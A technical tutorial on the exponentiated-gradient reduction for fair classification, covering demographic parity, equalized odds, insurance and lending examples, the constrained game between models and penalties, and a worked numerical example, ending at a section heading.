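# Exponentiated-gradient reductions for group fairness, in classification, regression and insurance pricing

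## Group fairness and the idea of a reduction

Group fairness is a family of statistical rules for automated decisions. Each rule requires some rate or average, computed from a model's predictions, to be equal across groups of people, such as men and women. An exponentiated-gradient reduction trains a model under such a rule. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm many times on reweighted data, while a second procedure raises the penalty on whichever part of the rule the models violate. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) published the method for yes/no decisions in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. Later work extended it to predictions of numbers, including insurance prices.

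A model that leaves out sex can still discriminate by sex, because other variables may be correlated with it. The European Union has forbidden insurers to price by sex since 21 December 2012. Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, studied one German insurer's motor contracts from 2011, about 25,000 held by men and 13,000 by women. They fitted a regression that approximated the premiums from the insurer's own rating factors. When they refitted it without sex, the share of the variation in premiums that it explained fell by less than 1%. Men's cars averaged 83.7 kilowatts of engine power and women's 68.2, so engine power could partly stand in for sex.

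A gap between men's and women's premiums can survive the ban for two different reasons. Men may simply have more powerful cars, and powerful cars may cost more to insure whoever drives them. Or the price attached to engine power may rise after the ban, because engine power now carries information about sex. Aseervatham and colleagues separated the two by estimating every factor's weight with sex still in the regression and only then averaging sex out. For middle-aged drivers this gave almost the same premiums as just deleting sex. For young and old drivers it didn't, and the difference was largest for young women. (Before the ban, men aged 21 to 25 paid about €129 a year more than comparable women.)

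Lending has the same problem. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), alleged that the lender Earnest had scored applicants partly on the average loan default rate of their college, and that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Earnest denied the allegations and settled. The suspect variable in that case was easy to identify. But the law firm Relman Colfax (2024), which monitored the lender Upstart, found lower approval rates for Black applicants even though it found no evidence that any variable in Upstart's model was a close proxy for a protected group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, use the term "redundant encodings" for information about the protected attribute that is also contained in other features. If many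 harmless-looking features each contain a little of this information, deleting columns won't remove it, and one has to apply the fairness requirement to the predictions instead.

### Two rules for predictions

Each training example has three parts. X is the list of features, which for a loan might be income, payment history, loan amount and zip code. A is the protected attribute, which defines the groups we compare when measuring fairness. X may or may not include A. Y is the outcome, which for a loan is 1 if the person repaid and 0 if not. A model h uses X to predict 0 or 1. A model that predicts a quantity, such as expected claims cost, is usually called f instead.

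Demographic parity requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the protected attribute:

P[h(X) = ŷ | A = a] = P[h(X) = ŷ] for every group a and every prediction ŷ.

For a yes/no model, this means equal selection rates, E[h(X) | A = a] = E[h(X)], because the average of a yes/no prediction determines its distribution. For a model f that predicts numbers, equal averages, called mean parity, are a weaker condition than independence.

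Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires independence only among people with the same true outcome:

P[h(X) = ŷ | A = a, Y = y] = P[h(X) = ŷ | Y = y] for every a, y and ŷ.

With yes/no predictions, this means the groups must have the same true positive rate (the share of repayers the lender approves) and the same false positive rate (the share of defaulters it approves).

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group 1, of whom 60 would repay, and 100 from group 2, of whom 30 would. The table gives the results of three invented models.

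| Model | Selection rate, group 1 | Selection rate, group 2 | True positive rate (1 / 2) | False positive rate (1 / 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 60% | 30% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Perfect in group 1, random in group 2 | 60% | 60% | 100% / 60% | 0% / 60% |
| Same error rates in both groups | 52% | 31% | 80% / 80% | 10% / 10% |

Only the middle model satisfies demographic parity, and it is the worst of the three for group 2. The lender picks 60 people from that group at random, turning away 12 who would have repaid and lending to 42 who won't. This illustrates the first standard objection to demographic parity, which is that it allows careless selection within a group so long as the totals match. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a deliberate version, in which a firm does business with the wrong members of a group, possibly to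 prove a point. Hardt and colleagues point out that it can also happen unintentionally when there is little training data from one group.

The top row shows the other objection. Where repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor, which Hardt and colleagues say "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome". Equalized odds always permits it. The perfect predictor here also fails the four-fifths rule, a looser test that US employment regulators use, which calls for each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. Its selection rates are 30% and 60%, so the lower is half the higher.

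A lender in this position also cannot satisfy both rules with a useful model. A group's selection rate is its true positive rate times its share of repayers, plus its false positive rate times its share of defaulters. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). Equal selection rates then require 0.6·TPR + 0.4·FPR = 0.3·TPR + 0.7·FPR, which holds only if TPR = FPR. Repayers and defaulters would then have the same chance of a loan, so the prediction would carry no information about repayment.

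People choose demographic parity mostly because they doubt Y. A "perfect" predictor reproduces the recorded outcome, which may itself be unfair. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) gives the example of labels assigned by hand. If the labellers marked one group down, a rule that conditions on those labels carries their bias forward. Demographic parity does not depend on Y, which is why *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) recommends it where the true label is missing or untrustworthy.

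One can also defend demographic parity by accepting the record but objecting to the history behind it. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, distinguish the potential people are born with, the abilities they develop, and the measurements a decision-maker has of those abilities. Unequal schooling can cause groups with the same potential to develop different abilities, and a bad test can give groups with the same abilities different measurements. Hertweck and colleagues use two counterexamples to reject the general rule that demographic parity is right exactly when injustice or mismeasurement caused the group differences. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) also warns that enforcing parity might harm the group it was supposed to help. The 42 future defaulters in the table illustrate one way that could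 happen.

The doubt about Y is more serious for some outcomes than for others. A manager's rating of an employee is an opinion, while an insurer's record of claims paid is closer to a fact, although people differ in how readily they report a loss. A defender of demographic parity in insurance therefore probably has to rely more on the argument from history.

### Where to intervene

Once we have chosen a fairness rule, we can impose it before, during or after training. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025), a documentation scheme for bias mitigation methods, uses this division and notes what each stage requires of the model.

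Preprocessing methods change the data before training. For instance, they may reweight the examples until the protected attribute and the label are no longer associated. These methods are easy to combine with different learners, although reweighting needs a learner that accepts weights. Agarwal and colleagues object that one transformed data set has to serve every learning algorithm, and that the resulting models often remain substantially unfair.

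Methods that work during training change the learning algorithm, usually by adding a fairness term to the quantity it minimises. In 2018 most of these methods were designed for particular kinds of model, such as support vector machines. Many also enforced a weaker condition than the intended fairness criterion, such as a lack of correlation between the prediction and the protected attribute.

One can adjust a model's output after training without changing the model itself. Hardt and colleagues do this for equalized odds by giving each group its own cut-off on the model's score, with some randomness where no fixed cut-off works. The method guarantees fairness, but it doesn't always find the most accurate fair model. The lender must also know each new applicant's group to apply the right cut-off, which seems to rule the method out for an insurer that the law forbids to price by sex.

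### Solving a new problem with an old solver

In computer science, a reduction solves a new problem by calling a solver for an old one. For example, a yes/no classifier can be used to recognise the ten digits by training one copy per digit ("is it a 3 or not?") and choosing the digit that gets the most confident "yes". This requires preparing the classifier's inputs and combining its outputs, but no change to the classifier itself. *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (Alabi, 2019) describes the old solver in fair learning as a black-box optimizer, a program that one calls without looking inside.

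With a reduction, any improvement in the solver for the old problem carries over to the new one with no extra work. The drawback is that the solver must be called many times, and here each call means training a model from scratch. A guarantee for the whole procedure also assumes that the solver does solve the old problem, which may not be true for a complicated model.

The old problem that Agarwal and colleagues chose is cost-sensitive classification. Ordinary training charges 1 for every mistake. In the cost-sensitive version each example i has its own two costs, C⁰ᵢ for a prediction of 0 and C¹ᵢ for a prediction of 1, and the learner looks for the model h that minimises the total:

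Σᵢ [ h(Xᵢ)·C¹ᵢ + (1 − h(Xᵢ))·C⁰ᵢ ].

This sounds as if it needs special software, but it is the same thing as weighted classification, which many standard programs already do. Whatever the model predicts, example i costs at least the smaller of its two costs. Predicting the dearer label adds the difference between them. The unavoidable part doesn't depend on h, so it drops out, and what remains is a weighted count of mistakes:

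Σᵢ Wᵢ · 1[h(Xᵢ) ≠ Y′ᵢ], with weight Wᵢ = |C⁰ᵢ − C¹ᵢ|.

The new label Y′ᵢ is the prediction with the lower cost, or 1 if the costs are equal. The indicator 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Consider an applicant from group 2 who defaulted. With no fairness rule, rejecting this person costs 0 and approving costs 1, so the label is 0 and the weight is 1. Now suppose group 2's selection rate is too low, and we subtract 0.3 from the cost of every approval in that group to raise it. Approving the defaulter now costs 0.7, so the label is still 0 but the weight falls to 0.7. For a group 2 applicant who repaid, approval costs −0.3 and rejection costs 1, so the label is 1 and the weight is 1.3. The learner is therefore penalized more for rejecting people who resemble the repayer and less for approving people who resemble the defaulter.

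A discount of 1.4 flips the defaulter's label from 0 to 1, because approval has a cost of −0.4 and rejection a cost of 0. The example enters training with weight 0.4. Its label now marks the lower-cost prediction, given how strongly the fairness rule is enforced, rather than whether the applicant defaulted.

Costs like these bring the fairness rule into the training data. The base learner, the ordinary algorithm that the reduction calls repeatedly, receives features, labels and weights, and contains no fairness rule itself. The example leaves open who sets the discount and how large it should be. The exponentiated-gradient procedure sets it by adjusting the costs after each round of training.

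Alekh Agarwal, Alina Beygelzimer, Miroslav Dudík and John Langford wrote the first version of this work, *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, for a 2017 workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. Hanna Wallach joined them for the full paper, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. They wanted to keep the convenience of methods that wrap around an existing learner without the drawbacks of those methods. Their reduction works with any class of model for which a cost-sensitive learner exists, from logistic regression to boosted decision trees. It handles any fairness rule that can be written as linear constraints on group averages, including demographic parity and equalized odds. Because A enters only through the training costs, the finished model can predict from X alone, so the lender need not ask a new applicant's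 race or sex.

The training data must still record A for every person, and Agarwal and colleagues left the case where it doesn't as an open problem. This requirement is an obstacle for race. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) used zip codes and a proxy for race to audit the quotes of 34 Illinois motor insurers. They found that quotes were $34 to $158 a year higher in minority zip codes than in white zip codes of comparable risk. They present this result as an illustration, not as a judgment of any single insurer.

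## Turning a fairness rule into linear constraints and a game

The lending example used an arbitrary discount on approvals in group 2. To calculate the right discount, we first need the fairness rule as a list of inequalities. Agarwal and colleagues write every rule in the same form:

Mμ(h) ≤ c.

Here μ(h) is a list of averages that describe the model h. Each row of the matrix M combines some of these averages into one constraint, and c holds the limits. Each entry of μ(h) is a conditional average:

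μⱼ(h) = E[gⱼ(X, A, Y, h(X)) | ℰⱼ].

The event ℰⱼ specifies which people we average over, such as the applicants in group 1. The function gⱼ gives each of them a number between 0 and 1, usually the prediction h(X).

Demographic parity with two groups requires the groups' selection rates, μ₁ and μ₂, to equal the overall selection rate μ⋆. The equations μ₁ = μ⋆ and μ₂ = μ⋆ are each equivalent to two inequalities, so M has four rows. The last column of the table gives the value of each row for the perfect predictor in the lending example, which selects 60% of group 1, 30% of group 2 and 45% overall.

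| Constraint | Weight on μ₁ | Weight on μ₂ | Weight on μ⋆ | Value for the perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 not above the overall rate | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.15 |
| Group 1 not below the overall rate | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.15 |
| Group 2 not above the overall rate | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.15 |
| Group 2 not below the overall rate | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.15 |

Exact parity sets every entry of c to 0, so the perfect predictor breaks two of the four constraints. In practice we allow some slack ε, partly because sample averages differ from population averages. The slack limits each group's distance from the overall rate, not the gap between the groups. With two groups of equal size, a slack of 0.05 allows a gap of 0.10. If one group makes up 90% of applicants, the same slack allows a gap of about 0.056, because the smaller group's distance from the overall rate is then nearly the whole gap.

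Equalized odds works the same way, except that each average also conditions on the true outcome. We compare the selection rate among group 1's repayers with the rate among all repayers, and do the same for every other combination of group and outcome. With two groups, this gives six averages and eight inequalities. We can stack the rows for several rules into one matrix, but this doesn't remove the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds when repayment rates differ.

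### Which rules fit

The only real restriction on the form is that the event ℰⱼ may not depend on the model, though it may depend on the features, the group and the true outcome. For example, a group's selection rate is its number of approvals divided by its size, which the model does not affect. Each extra approval therefore changes the rate by a fixed amount, so the reduction can express the rule as a cost per approval.

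Predictive parity violates the restriction. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines it as an equal chance of the positive outcome, across groups, among people whom the model marks as positive. For a lender, the same share of approved applicants must repay in every group. The denominator of that share is the number of approvals, which changes with the model. Suppose one model approves 10 people in group 1, of whom 9 repay, and another approves 90, of whom 54 repay. The shares are 90% and 60%. If we toss a coin to choose between the models, we expect 50 approvals and 31.5 repayments, a share of 63%, which is below the 75% midpoint of the two shares.

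| Rule | What must be equal across groups | Fits the form? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | Yes |
| Equal opportunity | Selection rate among people with Y = 1 | Yes |
| Error-rate balance | False positive rate and false negative rate | Yes |
| Accuracy equality | Share of correct predictions | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Share with Y = 1 among those selected | No |
| False omission parity | Share with Y = 1 among those rejected | No |
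| Calibration | Share with Y = 1 at each level of a score | No |
| Treatment equality | Ratio of false negatives to false positives | No |

Equal opportunity applies equalized odds only to people with the good outcome. For yes/no predictions, error-rate balance is the same as equalized odds. Accuracy equality fits because gⱼ, unlike ℰⱼ, may depend on the prediction, so we can set gⱼ to 1 when the prediction is correct. Agarwal and colleagues also list treatment equality among the rules that fit, without giving details. Including it seems to be a mistake. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *fairret*, a framework for adding fairness penalties to training, classify treatment equality as a ratio whose denominator depends on the model.

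One of the excluded rules, predictive parity, was at issue in a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica called the tool biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that it satisfied predictive parity. The reduction can enforce ProPublica's criterion, equal false positive rates, but not Northpointe's.

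Chouldechova showed that no useful tool could have satisfied both. In any group, with p the share who reoffend, PPV the share of high-risk defendants who reoffend, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates,

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

In the COMPAS data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If a tool had a PPV of 65% and an FNR of 35% in both groups, its false positive rate would have to be 36% for black defendants and 22% for white defendants.

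There is a way to bring ratio rules back into the linear form, which is to fix the common value in advance. If exactly 70% of approved applicants must repay in every group, we can multiply through by the number of approvals and get

E[h(X)·(Y − 0.7) | A = a] = 0 for every group a.

This conditions only on the group. But nobody knows in advance that 70% is the best value. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, divide the possible values into narrow bands, solve one linear problem per band and keep the most accurate result. If the lowest group's value must be at least 80% of the highest group's, with a tolerance of 0.01, their procedure solves at most 80 such problems. Buyl and colleagues avoid the search by taking the value from the current model and letting it change during training. They have no formal guarantee that this converges, though it worked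 well in their experiments.

*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) searches a grid of values while adjusting a finished model's output. It also requires each group's number of approvals to stay above zero, since a model that approves nobody satisfies the multiplied-out equation trivially. One could run the exponentiated-gradient reduction at each point of a similar grid, but each point would need its own long series of trainings.

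### Why the search is over mixtures

Linear constraints alone don't make the problem easy. There is generally no decision tree a third of the way from one tree to another, so the search for the best single model can jump between very different candidates.

Agarwal and colleagues search over randomized predictors instead. A randomized predictor Q is a set of models with probabilities, and it draws one of the models at random for each prediction. Its error and its averages are

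err(Q) = Σₕ Q(h)·err(h) and μ(Q) = Σₕ Q(h)·μ(h).

The second equation holds only because ℰⱼ does not depend on which model we draw. It would fail for predictive parity, as we saw with the coin toss between two lenders' models. Both equations are linear in the probabilities, and any weighted average of two mixtures is itself a mixture. Minimising err(Q) subject to Mμ(Q) ≤ c is therefore a linear programme, and so convex, even if the individual models are decision trees or neural networks.

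Here are three invented models for two groups of equal size. Disparity is the selection rate of group 1 minus the overall rate, and the rule allows at most 0.05.

| Predictor | Error | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Model h₁ | 10% | 0.15 |
| Model h₂ | 15% | 0.10 |
| Model h₃ | 19% | 0 |
| Mixture: h₁ with probability 1/3, h₃ with probability 2/3 | 16% | 0.05 |

Only h₃ obeys the rule among the single models, with an error of 19%. The mixture also obeys it, with an error of 16%. If we plot error against disparity, the mixtures of h₁ and h₃ form the straight line between the points for h₁ and h₃. h₂ lies above this line. A mixture with probability 2/3 on h₁ has the same disparity as h₂ but a lower error of 13%, so h₂ is never worth using.

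A mixture can satisfy a fairness rule that all of its models break. For example, an equal mixture of a model with disparity 0.10 and a model with disparity −0.10 has a disparity of 0. Hardt and colleagues use randomized cut-offs for the same purpose. Deciding someone's loan by a random draw between models may be objectionable in practice, but that is a separate question from the mathematics.

*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, a 2018 paper from Google AI and Cornell University, proves that the best mixture needs at most m + 1 models for m constraints. The example needs only two because only one constraint binds.

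### A game between models and penalties

The linear programme has one variable for every model that the base learner could produce, which may be infinitely many. No solver can list them all. Agarwal and colleagues get around this by moving the constraints into the quantity to minimise. They give each constraint a multiplier λₖ ≥ 0 and form the Lagrangian

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + λᵀ(Mμ(Q) − c).

A violated constraint adds its multiplier times the size of the violation. A constraint with room to spare subtracts from the total.

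We can treat L as the model player's loss in a zero-sum game. The model player chooses Q to minimize L, and the penalty player chooses λ to maximize it. If Q violates a constraint, the penalty player can increase L without limit by raising that constraint's multiplier. If Q satisfies every constraint, the penalty player can do no better than set all multipliers to 0, which leaves L equal to err(Q). The model player therefore minimizes its worst-case loss by choosing the most accurate mixture that satisfies every constraint, which is the solution of the original problem.

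For fixed multipliers, L is an unconstrained sum of costs over the training examples, plus a constant. The model player's best reply is therefore the solution to an ordinary cost-sensitive classification problem. The penalty player sets the discount on approvals in group 2 by choosing the multipliers.

With the three models above and one multiplier λ on disparity, the payments are:

- L(h₁, λ) = 0.10 + 0.10λ
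- L(h₂, λ) = 0.15 + 0.05λ
- L(h₃, λ) = 0.19 − 0.05λ

Below λ = 0.6, the model with the lowest penalized loss is h₁, which breaks the rule, so the penalty player gains by raising λ. Above 0.6 it is h₃, which satisfies the rule with slack, so the penalty player gains by dropping λ to 0. If the model player must choose a single model, the two players can cycle forever. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, point out that such cycling can happen whenever the training problem is not convex, and that allowing mixtures of models restores an equilibrium.

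The mixture of h₁ and h₃ has a penalized error of 0.16 for every λ, so the penalty player cannot gain by changing λ. At λ = 0.6, no model has a penalized error below 0.16, so the model player cannot gain by switching models either. The mixture and λ = 0.6 are therefore the saddle point. The multiplier at this point also gives the rate at which the lowest achievable error falls as the permitted disparity rises, so raising the permitted disparity from 0.05 to 0.06 lowers that error by 0.006.

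A saddle point exists if L is linear in each player's choice and both players choose from convex, closed and bounded sets. The set of mixtures meets these conditions, but the set of all non-negative multipliers is unbounded, so Agarwal and colleagues cap the sum of the multipliers at a number B. The penalty player's best reply to a mixture is then to set every multiplier to 0 if the mixture satisfies all the constraints, and otherwise to put the whole of B on the most violated constraint.

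Because of the cap, the model player may do better by violating a constraint and accepting the penalty. In the example, a cap of 0.5 is too low. Error plus penalty would be 0.15 for h₁ and 0.165 for h₃, so the model player would keep choosing h₁ and the disparity would stay at 0.15. A high cap prevents this, because a violation larger than 1/B adds a penalty of more than 1 and can reduce error by at most 1. If the procedure stops when neither player can gain more than ν, and some mixture satisfies the constraints, the largest violation on the training data, beyond the slack, is at most (1 + 2ν)/B. For B = 100 and ν = 0.01, this bound is 0.0102. A larger B lowers the bound but requires more rounds of training.

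A fixed fairness penalty in the training objective would be simpler than one that moves, but Cotter and colleagues argue that the right weight for a penalty depends on all the other penalties, whereas a constraint has an absolute meaning, such as "selection rates within 5 points". A fixed weight would also fail in the example, because any weight other than 0.6 gives h₁ or h₃ alone, and 0.6 leaves them tied.

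A selection rate changes in jumps as a model's parameters move, so gradient descent has no useful slope to follow. The reduction leaves this difficulty to the base learner. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the learner can solve its cost-sensitive problem, which keeps the game zero-sum. Cotter and colleagues instead let the model player train on a smooth approximation of each constraint while the penalty player measures the true one, so their game is no longer zero-sum.

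### Where the method of play comes from

In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) showed how to solve a zero-sum game by playing it repeatedly. They start from a table of losses in which one player picks a row and the other a column. Von Neumann's minmax theorem states that the order in which the players choose doesn't matter if both may randomize. Linear programming can find the best strategies unless the table is too large, as it usually is when it has an entry for every possible model.

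In their scheme one player keeps a weight on each of its n options. After every round it shrinks the weights of the options that would have done badly, by a factor that depends on the loss, and rescales the weights into probabilities. The opponent always makes its best reply. Freund and Schapire proved that after T rounds, with losses between 0 and 1, the first player's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed strategy by at most about

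√(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T.

So each player's average choice over all the rounds is within this distance of optimal. With five options, the distance is 0.058 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0057 after 100,000. The choices in individual rounds need not converge. In the lending game, play may keep switching between h₁ and h₃, but if h₁ is chosen in a third of the rounds, the average is exactly the mixture we want.

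Freund and Schapire used the same scheme to derive boosting, which combines many weak models into a strong one. A boosting algorithm puts weights on the training examples, trains a weak model on them, and then raises the weights of the examples the model got wrong. The fairness reduction instead puts adjustable weights on the constraints, and those weights determine the costs of the examples.

The name "exponentiated gradient" comes from *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors* (Kivinen and Warmuth, 1997), which studied a different problem. The task was to predict a sequence of numbers from a weighted sum of inputs, correcting the weights after each prediction. Gradient descent corrects each weight by subtracting a multiple of the gradient (the slope of the error with respect to that weight). Exponentiated gradient multiplies each weight by an exponential of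 the negative gradient, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. Both rules trade off a better fit against staying close to the old weights, but gradient descent measures closeness by squared distance and exponentiated gradient by relative entropy, a measure of how much one set of proportions differs from another.

This makes exponentiated gradient much better when few inputs matter. Kivinen and Warmuth considered a noise-free case with N inputs, each 1 or −1, where the target is the sum of k of them. Their upper bound on the total squared error is kN for gradient descent and 2k² ln(2N) for a version of exponentiated gradient that allows negative weights. With 3 relevant inputs out of 1,000, the bounds are 3,000 and about 137. Gradient descent has the better bound when nearly all inputs matter equally.

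The weights are positive and have a fixed sum, but the penalty player's multipliers may total less than B, so Agarwal and colleagues add a dummy option that holds the difference. The update is then equivalent to Freund and Schapire's earlier Hedge algorithm, which is essentially the one in their 1996 scheme. The number of constraints affects the speed only through its logarithm. Going from two groups under demographic parity to fifty groups under equalized odds raises the number of constraints from 4 to 200, but raises the logarithm in the bound only from 1.6 to 5.3.

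## The exponentiated-gradient loop, step by step

Agarwal and colleagues wrote the repeated game as a short program, Algorithm 1. Its inputs are the training data, the constraints with their slack, the cap B on the multipliers, a tolerance ν that decides when to stop, and a learning rate η that decides how fast the multipliers react to a violation. The program keeps a score θₖ for each constraint, and all the scores start at zero. Each round has five steps:

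1. Turn the scores into multipliers: λₖ = B·exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)).
2. Use the multipliers to set the costs of every training example, and call the base learner, which returns a model hₜ.
3. Average all the models so far into a mixture Q̂, with equal weight on each round, and average all the multipliers so far into λ̂.
4. Measure the gap, which is the most that either player could gain by moving away from these averages. If it is at most ν, stop and return Q̂ and λ̂.
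5. Otherwise raise each score by η times the amount by which hₜ violates that constraint beyond the slack. If hₜ satisfies the constraint with room to spare, this amount is negative and the score falls.

The 1 in the denominator of step 1 is the term for the dummy option, whose score is always zero. In the first round every option gets the same share of B. Demographic parity with two groups has four constraints, which makes five options with the dummy, so each multiplier starts at B/5.

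Adding 0.15 to θₖ in step 5 multiplies exp(θₖ) by exp(0.15), or about 1.16, and step 1 then rescales all the multipliers by a common factor. A multiplier can therefore shrink towards zero but never become negative. A score is a running total of past violations, so if the models keep violating a constraint by the same amount, its multiplier grows exponentially until the cap slows the growth. The violation beyond the slack is the slope of the Lagrangian L with respect to λₖ, hence the "gradient" in the method's name.

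Step 4 measures how far L rises from L(Q̂, λ̂) when the penalty player makes its best reply to Q̂, and how far it falls when the model player makes its best reply to λ̂. To find the model player's reply, we call the base learner again with the averaged multipliers. The gap is the larger of the two changes. This check doubles the number of trainings, but it shows how good the current mixture is. When the loop stops, no mixture that satisfies the constraints on the training data has a training error more than 2ν below that of Q̂.

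### The cost of predicting 1

Step 2 needs a formula for the costs. Under demographic parity each group a has two multipliers, one for a selection rate above the overall rate and one for a selection rate below it. They push in opposite directions, so only their difference affects the choice of model. Call this difference the net multiplier λₐ, which may be positive or negative. The Lagrangian for a single model h is then

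L = err(h) + Σₐ λₐ(μₐ − μ⋆) − (slack × sum of all the multipliers).

The last term doesn't depend on h, so the base learner can ignore it. Both rates in the middle term are averages over the n training examples:

μₐ = (1/n) Σᵢ h(Xᵢ)·1[Aᵢ = a]/pₐ and μ⋆ = (1/n) Σᵢ h(Xᵢ),

where pₐ is the share of examples in group a. If we collect everything that multiplies h(Xᵢ), the costs for a person in group A with outcome Y are

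C⁰ = 1[Y ≠ 0] and C¹ = 1[Y ≠ 1] + λ_A/p_A − Σₐ λₐ.

The first term of C¹ is the usual penalty for a mistake. The second is the effect of one more approval on the group's own approval rate. We divide by p_A because one approval changes a small group's rate more than a large group's. The third is the effect on the overall rate, which is the same for everyone.

The adjustments average to zero over all the examples, because Σₐ pₐ(λₐ/pₐ) = Σₐ λₐ. The penalty player can therefore penalize approvals in one group only by rewarding them in another. If group 1 has 90% of the applicants and each of its approvals carries a penalty of 0.05, each approval in group 2 must carry a reward of 0.45.

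For equalized odds the same steps give

C¹ = 1[Y ≠ 1] + λ_(A,Y)/p_(A,Y) − Σₐ λ_(a,Y)/p_Y,

where p_(A,Y) is the share of examples with that group and outcome, and p_Y is the share with that outcome in any group. Take the lender with 60 repayers in group 1, 30 in group 2 and 200 applicants in all. Suppose group 2's true positive rate is too low and its net multiplier for repayers is −0.1, with the other multipliers at zero. Approving a repayer in group 2 then costs 0.44 less than before, and approving a repayer in group 1 costs 0.22 more. The costs for defaulters don't change, because their rates have multipliers of their own.

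### Three rounds by hand

Suppose two groups have equal size, the slack is 0.05, B = 2 and η = 1, and the base learner can produce only two models. Model 1 has an error of 0.10 and selects 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. Model 2 has an error of 0.18 and selects 40% of each group. Both models select 40% of people overall, so under model 1, group 1's selection rate is 0.20 above the overall rate and group 2's is 0.20 below it.

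In round 1 all four multipliers are 2/5 = 0.4. They cancel to a net multiplier of zero in each group, so the costs are the same as in ordinary training. The base learner returns model 1, which has the lower error.

Model 1 breaks two constraints by 0.20, which is 0.15 more than the slack allows, so their scores rise to 0.15. It satisfies the two opposite constraints with 0.25 to spare, so their scores fall to −0.25. In round 2, exp(0.15) = 1.162 and exp(−0.25) = 0.779, and the denominator is 1 + 2(1.162 + 0.779) = 4.881. The multipliers are 0.476 on each broken constraint and 0.319 on each of the other two. The net multiplier is 0.157 for group 1 and −0.157 for group 2.

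With p = 1/2 and net multipliers that sum to zero, an approval now adds 0.157/0.5 = 0.31 to the loss in group 1 and subtracts 0.31 in group 2. In group 1, a person with Y = 1 enters training with a weight of 0.69 and a person with Y = 0 with a weight of 1.31. In group 2, the weights are reversed. Model 1 approves more people in group 1, which raises its penalized error to 0.10 + 0.157·0.20 + 0.157·0.20 = 0.163. Model 2's penalized error stays at 0.18 because its approvals are evenly split and the adjustments cancel. Model 1 again has the lower penalized error, and the scores move by the same amounts as before.

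| Round | Net multiplier, group 1 | Extra cost per approval, group 1 / group 2 | Penalized error, model 1 | Penalized error, model 2 | Model returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.100 | 0.180 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.157 | +0.31 / −0.31 | 0.163 | 0.180 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.303 | +0.61 / −0.61 | 0.221 | 0.180 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.299 | +0.60 / −0.60 | 0.220 | 0.180 | 2 |
| 29 | 0.196 | +0.39 / −0.39 | 0.178 | 0.180 | 1 |

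(The penalized errors leave out the slack term, which is the same for both models.)

Model 2 wins in round 3. It satisfies every constraint by a margin equal to the slack, so each score falls by only 0.05 a round and the penalty on model 1 shrinks slowly. Model 1 doesn't win again until round 29. After that, model 2 wins 13 rounds in a row before model 1's next win, and model 2's following two runs last 8 and 6 rounds.

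After round 1, the average is model 1 alone, with L(Q̂, λ̂) = 0.02. The penalty player could raise this to 0.10 + 2·0.15 = 0.40 by putting all of B on a violated constraint, so the gap is 0.38. After round 3, the gap has fallen to 0.21.

### Where the play settles

The score of the broken constraint determines the long-run mixture. It rises by 0.15 in each round where model 1 is chosen and falls by 0.05 in each round where model 2 is chosen. If model 1 were chosen in more than a quarter of the rounds, the score would keep rising until the penalty on model 1 was high enough for model 2 to be chosen instead; if in fewer, the score would keep falling until model 1 was chosen again. The score is steady only when model 2 is chosen three times as often as model 1, so the mixture approaches 25% model 1 and 75% model 2.

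The linear programme has the same solution. A mixture with a share q of model 1 has a disparity of 0.20q, which can't exceed the slack of 0.05, so q can be at most 0.25. Model 1 is more accurate than model 2, so the best mixture uses q = 0.25. It selects 45% of group 1 and 35% of group 2. Its error is 0.25·0.10 + 0.75·0.18 = 0.16, compared with 0.18 for model 2, the only single model that satisfies the constraint.

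The multipliers on the two broken constraints settle at 0.2 each, and the other two shrink to zero. At these values both models have the same L, 0.16 with the slack term included, so the base learner could return either one. The multipliers total 0.4, well below the cap of 2.

Convergence is slow even in this tiny problem. For a multiplier to fall to 0.2, its score has to drop from 0 to about −2.08, which requires model 2 to be chosen in far more than its long-run share of rounds. Those early rounds stay in the average, so once the multipliers have settled, model 1's share after T rounds is roughly 0.25 − 10.4/T. After 1,000 rounds it is still about 24%.

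### The bound on the number of rounds

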